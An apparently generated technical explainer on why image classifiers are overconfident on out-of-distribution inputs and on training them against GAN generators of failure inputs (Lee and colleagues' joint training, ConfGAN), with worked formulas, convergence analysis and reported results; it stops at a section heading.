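# Training a classifier against a generator of its own failure inputs to keep it unconfident on unfamiliar data

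## Why is a classifier confident about inputs unlike its training data?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits. It learns from labelled examples, and standard training assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as those examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It often fails in use. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on certain skin lesions that receives, in a clinic, a picture of another condition or of skin with no lesion. The network has no output for "none of these", so it picks a lesion type anyway.

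An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source, in which case it may not belong to any of the classes. The classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class, and a failure input is an OOD input on which that confidence is high. One remedy is to train a second network to generate failure inputs while training the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on those inputs.

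### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and horse gives a picture the scores 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 158.5, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 93.6%. If the cat score rises from 5 to 7, the confidence rises to 99.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to this fast growth of the exponential. Small additions to a score shift the probabilities a great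 deal, and an even spread is rare because it needs nearly equal scores.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. If every score in the example were eight lower, at −3, −6 and −7, the probabilities would stay the same, with cat still at 93.6%. Low scores for every class might have indicated that the picture resembles none of them, but softmax removes that information.

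### What the training loss leaves out

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for N training examples is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where y is the correct label of the input x. For the cat above, the loss is 0.066 at a confidence of 93.6% and 0.009 at 99.1%. It never quite reaches zero. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out the consequence: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them. The result can be extreme. In the classifiers that *ADS-C* (2026) examines, the median confidence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes of animals and vehicles, exceeds 99.999%.

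The training loss is a sum over the training examples only. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training picture have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs, so training does not favor the one that gives every class equal probability when shown noise. The network's behavior on OOD inputs is a by-product of weights fitted for another purpose. Those weights tend to produce large gaps between scores, and for common networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero), a theorem shows that confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the data in almost any direction.

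### The failure in practice

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until it misread only 1.69% of the test digits. Its average confidence was 91% on random Gaussian noise and 92% on typeface characters. An even spread over the ten digits would have given 10%.

That was a three-layer network from 2016, but larger ones behave much the same. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 98% on CIFAR-10 test photos, 84% on SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and 86% on noise. The gap was wider for a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which averaged 80% on ImageNet's test set and between 36% and 48% on five collections of other photos. Those lower figures are less alarming, but they are still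 far above the 0.1% that an even spread over ImageNet's thousand classes would give.

A classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs also depends partly on chance. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. On some seeds, the cross-entropy classifiers gave highly confident labels to SVHN digits, which don't look like any animal or vehicle in the training set. The architecture and dataset therefore don't fully determine whether the failure occurs, and one run without it is weak evidence that the next will avoid it.

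### Two neighbouring problems

Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on familiar data. Guo and colleagues give the example that if a classifier is well calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Checking calibration this way requires a correct answer for each input, but none of the classifier's classes is correct for an out-of-distribution (OOD) image.

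A network can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. The plain MNIST classifier of Tang and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.21% on digits, yet its average confidence was 82% on the handwritten characters of EMNIST, a set that extends MNIST to letters. Even on familiar images, confidence can be too high or too low. Guo and colleagues found the networks of 2017 overconfident, while Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, but its confidence was too low. They also tested corrupted and unusual photos, but these were of the same ImageNet classes, so the results don't show how confident these networks are on pictures that belong to none of the classes.

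Catching a classifier's mistakes on familiar data is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that scores designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs using a network's internal features are consistently worse than plain confidence at telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

The other related problem is adversarial perturbation, in which someone slightly alters the pixels of a correctly classified picture until the predicted label changes. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a correct answer exists and the network misses it. OOD overconfidence doesn't require an attacker, as the noise images of Hendrycks and Gimpel were random. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) treats the two problems as related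 but different. They overlap when someone alters an OOD picture to raise the classifier's confidence.

### Ranking is not the same as low confidence

Confidence is useful even when it is too high, provided it is higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. A simple detector accepts an input if the confidence is above some threshold and rejects it otherwise. Two measures of such detectors recur throughout this literature:

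- AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.
- TNR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Some papers give the remainder instead, the share wrongly accepted.

Suppose a classifier receives 20 in-distribution pictures and gives ten of them confidence 0.99, nine 0.95 and one 0.60. It also receives five OOD pictures, with confidences 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50. Pairing each in-distribution picture with each OOD picture gives 100 pairs. The OOD picture at 0.97 ranks below ten of the in-distribution pictures, the next three rank below 19 each, and the last ranks below all 20. The OOD picture therefore has the lower confidence in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 87%. Accepting 95% of the in-distribution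 pictures, or 19 of the 20, requires a threshold of 0.95. That threshold rejects four of the five OOD pictures, for a TNR of 80%. Both figures look respectable even though the average confidence on the OOD pictures is 80%.

If every familiar picture gets 99.99% confidence and every OOD picture gets 99%, both measures are 100%, just as they would be if every OOD picture got 10%. The median in *ADS-C* is 99.999%, so an OOD input can rank lower and still get a very high confidence.

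Measured results show the same split between ranking and level. All the classifiers below had ordinary training.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Mean confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73% | 94% | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80% | 85% | Hein and colleagues |
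| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 57% | 71% | Hein and colleagues |

The last row has the lowest OOD confidence and the worst ranking. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and is harder to learn, so the classifier trained on it averaged only 75% confidence on its own test photos, and those scores overlap heavily with its scores on the street numbers. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar photos would reject only 13.5% of the street numbers.

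Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object more generally that the standard measures register how much the two groups of scores overlap but not how far apart they are. They simulated nine detectors, and the one that scored worst on their own measure, which rewards distance, had an AUROC above 95%. They also object that researchers often set a new threshold for each OOD test set. Someone who deploys a classifier has to choose one threshold in advance, without knowing what inputs it will receive, and a narrow gap between the groups leaves little margin for a bad choice. Whether the level of confidence matters beyond that depends on how it is used. A filter with a well-chosen threshold needs only the ranking, but a doctor who reads the confidence on a screen, or a program that acts on anything above 90%, needs the number itself to be low for unfamiliar inputs.

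Zhan and colleagues tested how well a classifier's confidence separates familiar inputs from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. Over five seeds, classifiers trained with cross-entropy had an average AUROC of 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Those trained with an alternative loss, generative cross-entropy, averaged 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This loss divides the probability that each training example gets for its correct class by the total probability that the network gives that class across the whole batch, so raising confidence on every example at once brings no gain. Against CIFAR-100, whose photos look much more like the training data, the advantage shrank to about a point (87.0% against 86.1%). AUROC measures how well confidence ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, so the SVHN results show that the ranking improved and varied less between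 seeds, but not how confident the improved classifiers still were about the digits.

### Networks and searches that produce inputs

Cross-entropy has no term for OOD inputs, so an obvious fix is to add one that penalizes confident answers on them (the confidence loss). Training with this penalty requires examples of OOD inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that there are almost infinitely many kinds, and nobody knows beforehand which will matter. They therefore generated the inputs with a modified version of the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014.

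The ordinary version has two parts. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real training data and not the generator's work. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

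Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a real photo and 0.2 for a generated one. The quantity is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. The generator's weights then change so that the discriminator outputs 0.6 for its image, and the quantity drops to about −1.02. Next, the discriminator's weights change to tell the two apart again, and the steps alternate. Ideally, training ends when the generated images match the training data so well that the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image. Salehi and colleagues note that in practice training is often unstable and hard to reproduce, and that the generator may collapse into making only a few kinds of image. The more basic problem here is that a successful generator produces in-distribution images, on which the classifier should be confident, so generating failure inputs requires a different reward.

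Adversarial training is similar but doesn't need a second network. Each training step searches for an input on which the current model does badly, then trains the model on it. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes the small change to each pixel that would worsen the model's output most, takes a step in that direction, pulls the image back if it has moved beyond a fixed distance from the start, and repeats. Hein and colleagues ran PGD from noise images to find nearby images that the model classified with high confidence, using 40 steps of 0.0075 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and letting no pixel move by more than 0.3. PGD has to run again for every image and stays near its starting point, whereas a trained generator makes each image in a single pass and doesn't have to stay near a starting image.

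## How is a classifier trained against a generator of its own failures?

Lee and colleagues trained the classifier, generator and discriminator together. A year later, Sricharan and Srivastava kept the classifier's loss but reversed the generator's reward in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018). They called their version ConfGAN.

### The confidence loss

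Penalizing confident answers on OOD inputs requires a measure of how far a prediction is from an even spread over the classes. Lee and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions q and p over K classes is

$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The confidence loss adds this divergence to the cross-entropy, with the uniform distribution U in first place:

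$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[KL(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

The cross-entropy term is the usual loss on labelled training examples. The KL term, or penalty, averages over OOD inputs, which need no labels because the target is always the even spread. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. Written out, the penalty on one input is

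$$KL(U \,\|\, p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

so it grows without limit as the probability of any one class approaches zero.

The cat photo from earlier has a cross-entropy of 0.066. If the classifier gives a generated image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the penalty on that image is 0.93 nats before weighting by β. With β = 1, the loss on the pair is 1.00, nearly all of it from the generated image. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.16.

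Lee and colleagues considered 21 values of β from 0 to 2, two batch sizes and three learning rates, and picked the settings with the lowest detection error on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. They therefore used real OOD images to choose the settings, though not in the joint training, and those images came from the same datasets as the later tests. Someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't tune β that way. There is no obvious default either, since Sricharan and Srivastava used β = 1 for handwritten characters and β = 0.1 for photos.

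### The three updates

In joint training, the generator's images take the place of the OOD inputs in the confidence loss. As before, G(z) and D(x) are the outputs of the generator and the discriminator. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images x and a batch of random lists z. Change the discriminator's weights to raise the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))).
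2. Draw new random lists. Change the generator's weights to lower the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) + β KL(U‖p), where p is the classifier's prediction for G(z).
3. Draw new random lists and a batch of labelled training images. Change the classifier's weights to lower the average of −log p(y|x) + β KL(U‖p), where the penalty again applies to the generated images.
4. Return to step 1.

Each of the first three steps changes one network and holds the other two fixed. In step 2, for example, the classifier only supplies gradients for updating the generator. The training program computes how the penalty depends on the class scores, how the scores depend on the generated image's pixels, and how the pixels depend on the generator's weights, then adjusts those weights. The discriminator's output contributes to the generator's update in the same way. The algorithm generates new images for every step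 and discards them afterward.

ConfGAN differs only in step 2, where it changes the generator's weights to raise, rather than lower, the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) + β KL(p‖U). This step also swaps the two distributions in the KL term, but the swap matters less than the change of direction.

### Two opposite rewards for the generator

Lee and colleagues train their generator to lower two terms. The first, log(1 − D(G(z))), falls as the discriminator's output for a generated image rises, so lowering it pulls generated images towards the training data, as in an ordinary generative adversarial network. Lowering the second, the penalty, moves them towards inputs on which the classifier is unsure. An image that lies close to the data without clearly belonging to a class keeps both terms low, so the generator is boundary-seeking.

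ConfGAN rewards its generator when the discriminator recognizes an image as generated and when the classifier is confident about that image. An image with both properties is a failure input, so this is a confidence-seeking generator.

Four invented images show how far apart the two objectives are. The classifier has three classes and β is 1.

| Generated image | Discriminator's output | Class probabilities | Boundary-seeking loss (lower is better) | ConfGAN reward (higher is better) |
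|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the data, confident | 0.50 | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.81 | 0.39 |
| Near the data, unsure | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Far from the data, unsure | 0.01 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Far from the data, confident | 0.01 | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.50 | 1.07 |

The boundary-seeking generator does best by producing the near-data image that the classifier is unsure about. It does worst by producing the failure input in the last row, which is the best option for ConfGAN's generator.

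The discriminator's update is the same in both methods, but it opposes the generator's update only in Lee and colleagues' method, where the generator's update raises D(G(z)) and the discriminator's lowers it. In ConfGAN both updates lower it, so generated images become easier to distinguish from real ones as training goes on. The discriminator's influence on the generator also fades. The gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's score (the number it converts into a probability) has size D, so the push away from the data is 0.50 for an image that the discriminator can't tell from a real one and 0.01 for one that it easily identifies as generated. Once an image is clearly not from the data, ConfGAN's objective barely pushes it further away, and nothing in the objective pulls it back towards realistic pictures.

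Unlike the boundary-seeking method, ConfGAN trains the generator against the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a generated image 90% confidence. In ConfGAN, the generator's step raises that confidence and the classifier's step lowers it. In the boundary-seeking method, step 2 changes the generator and step 3 changes the classifier, but both steps lower the same penalty on generated images.

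The classifier can still learn from a boundary-seeking generator. The discriminator term in the generator's loss pulls generated images towards the real ones, where the cross-entropy keeps the classifier confident, so some of them land where its confidence is too high. But the other term in the loss steers the generator away from those regions. Lee and colleagues accept this because they expect low confidence near the data to spread to inputs far away. Sricharan and Srivastava instead search the wider input space directly.

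Lee and colleagues also justify their penalty by treating exp(KL(U‖p)) as an estimate of how common an input is in the training data. Lowering the penalty would then move the generator toward rare inputs. The estimate works if the classifier is confident on familiar inputs and unsure elsewhere, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. Until then, the estimate is badly wrong on failure inputs. If the classifier gives a failure input probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the penalty is 3.51, so the input is estimated to be about 33 times as common as one with equal probabilities, even though it may not occur in the data at all.

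The demonstrations in the paper avoid this difficulty. To show that generated points settle around the edge of the data, Lee and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in the plane and a classifier already trained to be unsure about points from the surrounding box. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) object that such a classifier already has the information the generator is meant to supply. They ran the joint training without first training the classifier this way, using two classes of points from opposite parts of a sphere's surface. After much tuning, the generator produced points near the data, but they varied little and left parts of the edge uncovered.

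A plausible reason for the gaps is that an input that leaves the classifier unsure can lie between two classes as well as on the outer edge of the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020), which reuses the joint training, describes the KL term as training the generator to produce samples on the classifier's decision boundary, where classes tie. A generator that only produces samples between two classes can satisfy both of its loss terms without ever reaching the far side of either class. Lee and colleagues tried adding a term that penalizes similarity between generated images. It improved detection in most of their tests, but they left it optional because it made training more complex.

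ConfGAN has a different weakness, visible in the first row of the table. A large β risks a generator that copies familiar images, on which step 3 would then train the classifier to be unsure. This can happen once the classifier has become unsure about everything far from the data, because no failure inputs remain there and the generator's best option is an image that looks like the data. With K classes, the KL term for a fully confident prediction is log K. The generator's penalty for an image that the discriminator can't tell from the real ones is log 2, or 0.69, so the generator gains by copying the data whenever β log K is more than that. β log K is 3.85 in Sricharan and Srivastava's experiment on EMNIST characters, with 47 classes and β = 1, but only 0.23 in their experiment on CIFAR-10, with ten classes and β = 0.1.

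The formula contains that incentive, but the EMNIST images that Sricharan and Srivastava show don't suggest that the generator followed it. ConfGAN produced crisp but incomplete pieces of characters, whereas the boundary-seeking generator produced what looked like whole characters. For these data at least, the reversed objective changed the images as intended.

### Why ConfGAN uses both directions of KL

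The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The reversed KL, with the prediction in first place, is

$$KL(p \,\|\, U) = \log K - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of spread that runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K for an even spread. Both divergences are zero only for an even spread, but they treat confident predictions differently.

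Consider one update on the generated image with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The KL from uniform to prediction is −1.10 + 2.03 = 0.93 nats. The entropy of the prediction is 0.39, so the reversed KL is 1.10 − 0.39 = 0.70 nats. What moves the classifier is how fast these numbers change with each class score z:

$$\frac{\partial KL(U \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \frac{\partial KL(p \,\|\, U)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left(\log p_k + H(p)\right)$$

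The KL from uniform to prediction has a gradient of 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 for the top class and −0.28 for each of the other classes. The reversed KL has gradients of 0.26 and −0.13. Suppose for simplicity that the update subtracts these gradients directly from the scores. The top score starts 2.89 above the others. The KL from uniform to prediction shrinks this gap to 2.04 and lowers confidence from 90% to 79%, while the reversed KL shrinks it only to 2.50 and lowers confidence to 86%.

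The difference is much larger for more confident predictions:

| Class probabilities | KL from uniform to prediction | Gradient on top score | Reversed KL | Gradient on top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.000001 | 3.97 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Sricharan and Srivastava say they train the classifier on the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction because it gives stronger gradients for pushing predictions towards uniform. The reversed KL has almost no gradient when the classifier is 99.8% confident, so a classifier trained on it would hardly learn from its worst failures.

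They say only that they reverse the KL for the generator because it now maximizes the term. The last row of the table suggests a more specific reason. In that row, the classifier splits nearly all the probability evenly between two classes and gives almost none to the third. Its confidence is only 50%, yet the KL from uniform to prediction is higher than for the prediction at 99.8%. A generator trained to maximize that KL could increase it without limit by making images for which the classifier rules out one class, whether or not the classifier was confident about another. The reversed KL can't exceed log K, and it reaches that value only when a single class has all the probability. Its gradient shrinks as confidence rises, but that matters little once the generator has found a failure.

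A weak gradient is more of a problem at the other extreme, where the classifier's probabilities are nearly even. The two divergences behave alike there. For probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, each has a gradient of about 0.007 on the top score. If the classifier has learned to be unsure about all the images the generator currently makes, the KL term gives the generator almost no indication of where other failures lie.

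Using both directions of the KL divergence also means that ConfGAN's generator and classifier are not playing a strictly zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. For example, moving from the last row of the table to the row above it raises the reversed KL but lowers the KL from uniform to prediction. In most cases, though, the two updates change confidence in opposite directions.

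The ConfGAN paper contains two slips. It swaps the arguments in Lee and colleagues' penalty, and in one sentence it describes training the classifier towards low entropy on generated images, when the method requires high entropy.

### Does the training have to converge?

Lee and colleagues state that their algorithm is guaranteed to converge because it lowers the objective at every step. The objective in question covers all three networks:

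$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[KL(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid G(z)))] + \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights. The generator and classifier steps are designed to lower this objective, but the discriminator step is designed to raise it. In the earlier example of an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator's update lowered the last two terms from −0.33 to −1.02. If the discriminator's next update reduces its output for the generated image from 0.6 to 0.3, those terms rise to −0.46. The cross-entropy and the penalty don't depend on the discriminator, so they can't offset the rise. The argument therefore fails because the objective doesn't fall at every step.

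The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks describes the general difficulty that an update that lowers one player's loss may raise the other's. It reports that nobody at the time had a theoretical argument that such games should or should not converge when the updates change the weights of deep networks.

A modified convergence argument would require the discriminator to reach its best possible weights before each generator or classifier update. Small enough updates would then lower the objective's value at that optimum. Since this value can't fall below −log 4, it would converge, although the weights might not. But the algorithm takes only one discriminator step per round, and it uses random batches, so even an ordinary loss can rise from one step to the next.

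A failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false. For that one needs a case in which training never settles, and Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, provide one for ordinary generative adversarial networks. All the training data sit at the number 0. The generator has one weight, a, and always outputs a. The discriminator also has one weight, b, and can be written as

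$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{bx}}$$

The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, where the generator copies the data and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0 with a step size of 1, and each round updates the discriminator before the generator, the generator's output goes from 1 to 0.81, 0.53, 0.15 and then −0.35. It overshoots because b has grown to 1.10 by the time the output nears 0. Once the output passes the data, b starts to fall and eventually pushes the output back. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with infinitely small steps a² + b² never changes, so the weights circle the equilibrium forever. With simultaneous updates of any size, the weights move further away from it. With alternating updates, which Lee and colleagues use, the weights followed stable cycles in the experiments.

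The same example works with a classifier added. Suppose the data at 0 carry two labels equally often, and the classifier starts by giving each label probability 1/2 for every input. Its average cross-entropy on the data is then as low as possible, and its penalty is zero wherever the generator's output goes. Step 3 therefore leaves the classifier unchanged, and the generator and discriminator circle as before. This example meets every condition that Lee and colleagues state, for any value of β, so their guarantee does not hold in general. The modified argument also fails here because, when a is not 0, a larger weight of the right sign always improves the discriminator's score, so no best weight exists.

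The example is artificial and doesn't show that joint training usually fails. Mescheder and colleagues point to earlier proofs that training converges from a start near the equilibrium if the data and the generator's outputs are spread smoothly over the whole input space. Natural images probably aren't, since they occupy a thin part of the space of all pixel patterns. For such data, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training again converges from a nearby start if one penalizes the discriminator for having a steep slope at real images, or at generated ones. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues has no such penalty. The proofs also assume that the generator ends up copying the data, where a flat discriminator leaves it in place, but a boundary-seeking generator is supposed to end up somewhere else.

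Even in ordinary image generation, training can diverge early despite a guarantee of convergence near the equilibrium. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With the slope penalty on real images only, which has such a guarantee, training diverged early. With the penalty on both real and generated images, training was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds under the classic loss. It produced all 1,000 when they also changed the loss to compare each generated image with a real one. Stable training therefore doesn't ensure variety, and a generator of OOD inputs needs both.

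Results in game theory also make a simple guarantee that training will settle at an equilibrium unlikely. In a two-team zero-sum game, each team's members share one payoff, which is the negative of the other team's. Lee and colleagues' objective has this form, with the generator and classifier on one team and the discriminator alone on the other. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, 2021) constructed games with two players on each team in which standard gradient training and three refinements of it all fail to settle at an equilibrium, even when they start close to one.

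*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding an equilibrium when two players compete against one is complete for a class of problems called CLS. This means it is roughly as hard as finding, to high precision, a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that the problem is complete for a larger class, PPAD, when both teams have at least two members. These theorems apply to players who choose from finite lists of actions, so they don't directly settle what happens with neural networks.

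Sricharan and Srivastava do not claim that ConfGAN converges, and it could cycle in another way. Once the classifier becomes unsure about one kind of generated image, the generator may move on to another kind. The algorithm does not keep the earlier images, so no term in the loss keeps the classifier's confidence on them low, and that confidence may rise again.

Storing the generated images would prevent that. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) do this in *TIE*, without a discriminator. After each pass through the training data, they train the generator to make images to which the classifier assigns a requested set of class probabilities. If the classifier's uncertainty on an image exceeds its average on the training data by more than a set multiple of the standard deviation, they add the image to a growing set of examples for a reject class, an extra output for "none of the known classes".

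However, the threshold selects images that the classifier is already unsure about. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a similar generator with a target of 100% probability for a single class. It produced images that differed greatly from the training data but still received confident labels. TIE's rule would leave such images out of the reject class, even though they are the failure inputs that the classifier most needs to train on.

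## How far did confidence on unfamiliar images fall?

Lee and colleagues tested joint training on two 13-layer VGG networks, a standard convolutional design. One network classified CIFAR-10 photos and the other classified SVHN house numbers. Each network's OOD images came from the other network's dataset, from TinyImageNet (photos in 200 classes) and from LSUN (ten kinds of scene). The researchers shrank the TinyImageNet and LSUN images to 32 by 32 pixels. They accepted an image if the network's confidence was above a threshold.

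With LSUN scenes as the unfamiliar data, TNR at 95% TPR (the share of unfamiliar images rejected when 95% of familiar ones are accepted) rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for the SVHN classifier. The CIFAR-10 detector still accepted about six in ten LSUN scenes as familiar.

### Generated images against real outliers

Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers with the same penalty on real OOD images. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained to be unconfident on SVHN digits, and the SVHN classifier on CIFAR-10 photos. The table gives TNR at 95% TPR for all three kinds of training.

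| Classifier | OOD test images | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

Training on SVHN digits as outliers taught the CIFAR-10 classifier to reject digits and very little else. On TinyImageNet and LSUN, it did slightly worse than the classifier with ordinary training. Training with the generator, which needed no outside images, worked much better on those two datasets. For the SVHN classifier, training on real CIFAR-10 photos as outliers beat the generator in every comparison. Low confidence on those photos carried over to other photos, probably because CIFAR-10 is far more varied than a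 set of house numbers.

Lee and colleagues also trained the classifier to be unsure about images from an ordinary generative adversarial network, which they had trained beforehand to imitate the familiar data. This often improved detection, though not always. The boundary-seeking generator did better in every case, but the ordinary network's gains suggest that part of the benefit comes from flaws that any generator's images have.

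### Did confidence itself fall?

Lee and colleagues give no average confidence on OOD images for the jointly trained classifiers, so how far the generator lowered it is unknown. TNR and AUROC measure ranking, not the level of confidence. The nearest evidence is a set of histograms from a smaller network trained on SVHN, with real CIFAR-10 photos as outliers. Its confidence was low on TinyImageNet, LSUN and noise, none of which it had trained on. The penalty can therefore lower confidence as well as improve the ranking, at least with real outliers and an easy task.

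The calibration results cover only familiar images. Joint training cut the expected calibration error from 18.45% to 14.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.30% to 5.13% on SVHN. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus calibration error, and it equals that sum if the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, average confidence on CIFAR-10 test photos fell from 98.6% to 96.0% while accuracy stayed at about 80%, so the classifier was still badly overconfident even on familiar images.

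Temperature scaling, a much simpler fix, improved calibration more than joint training did. Before the softmax, it divides every class score by a single constant chosen after training. This reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 18.45% to 7.07%, and adding joint training reduced it only slightly further, to 6.19%. Adding joint training helped more on SVHN, where it reduced the error from 2.80% with temperature scaling alone to 1.39%.

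### ConfGAN's two experiments

Sricharan and Srivastava first tested ConfGAN on handwriting, training LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on EMNIST characters. The OOD images came from FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They compared ConfGAN with ordinary training, with the boundary-seeking generator, and with an "oracle" classifier that had trained on FashionMNIST. The oracle shows roughly what is possible when the unfamiliar images are known in advance. ConfGAN came close to the oracle and clearly beat the boundary-seeking generator, but the paper shows this only as curves, without numbers.

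The second experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 part of Lee and colleagues' study, with a VGG classifier and out-of-distribution images from SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. ConfGAN beat the boundary-seeking generator on all three datasets, with an average AUROC gain of about 12%. Only an oracle trained and tested on SVHN did better than ConfGAN.

Sricharan and Srivastava don't specify whether the 12% is in percentage points or relative to the earlier figure. Lee and colleagues' jointly trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUROC of 71.3% on nearly the same test sets. If the re-run matched that, a gain of 12 percentage points would put ConfGAN at about 83%, and a relative gain of 12% would put it at about 80%. Sricharan and Srivastava report no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on the random seed.

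### How much the original figures can support

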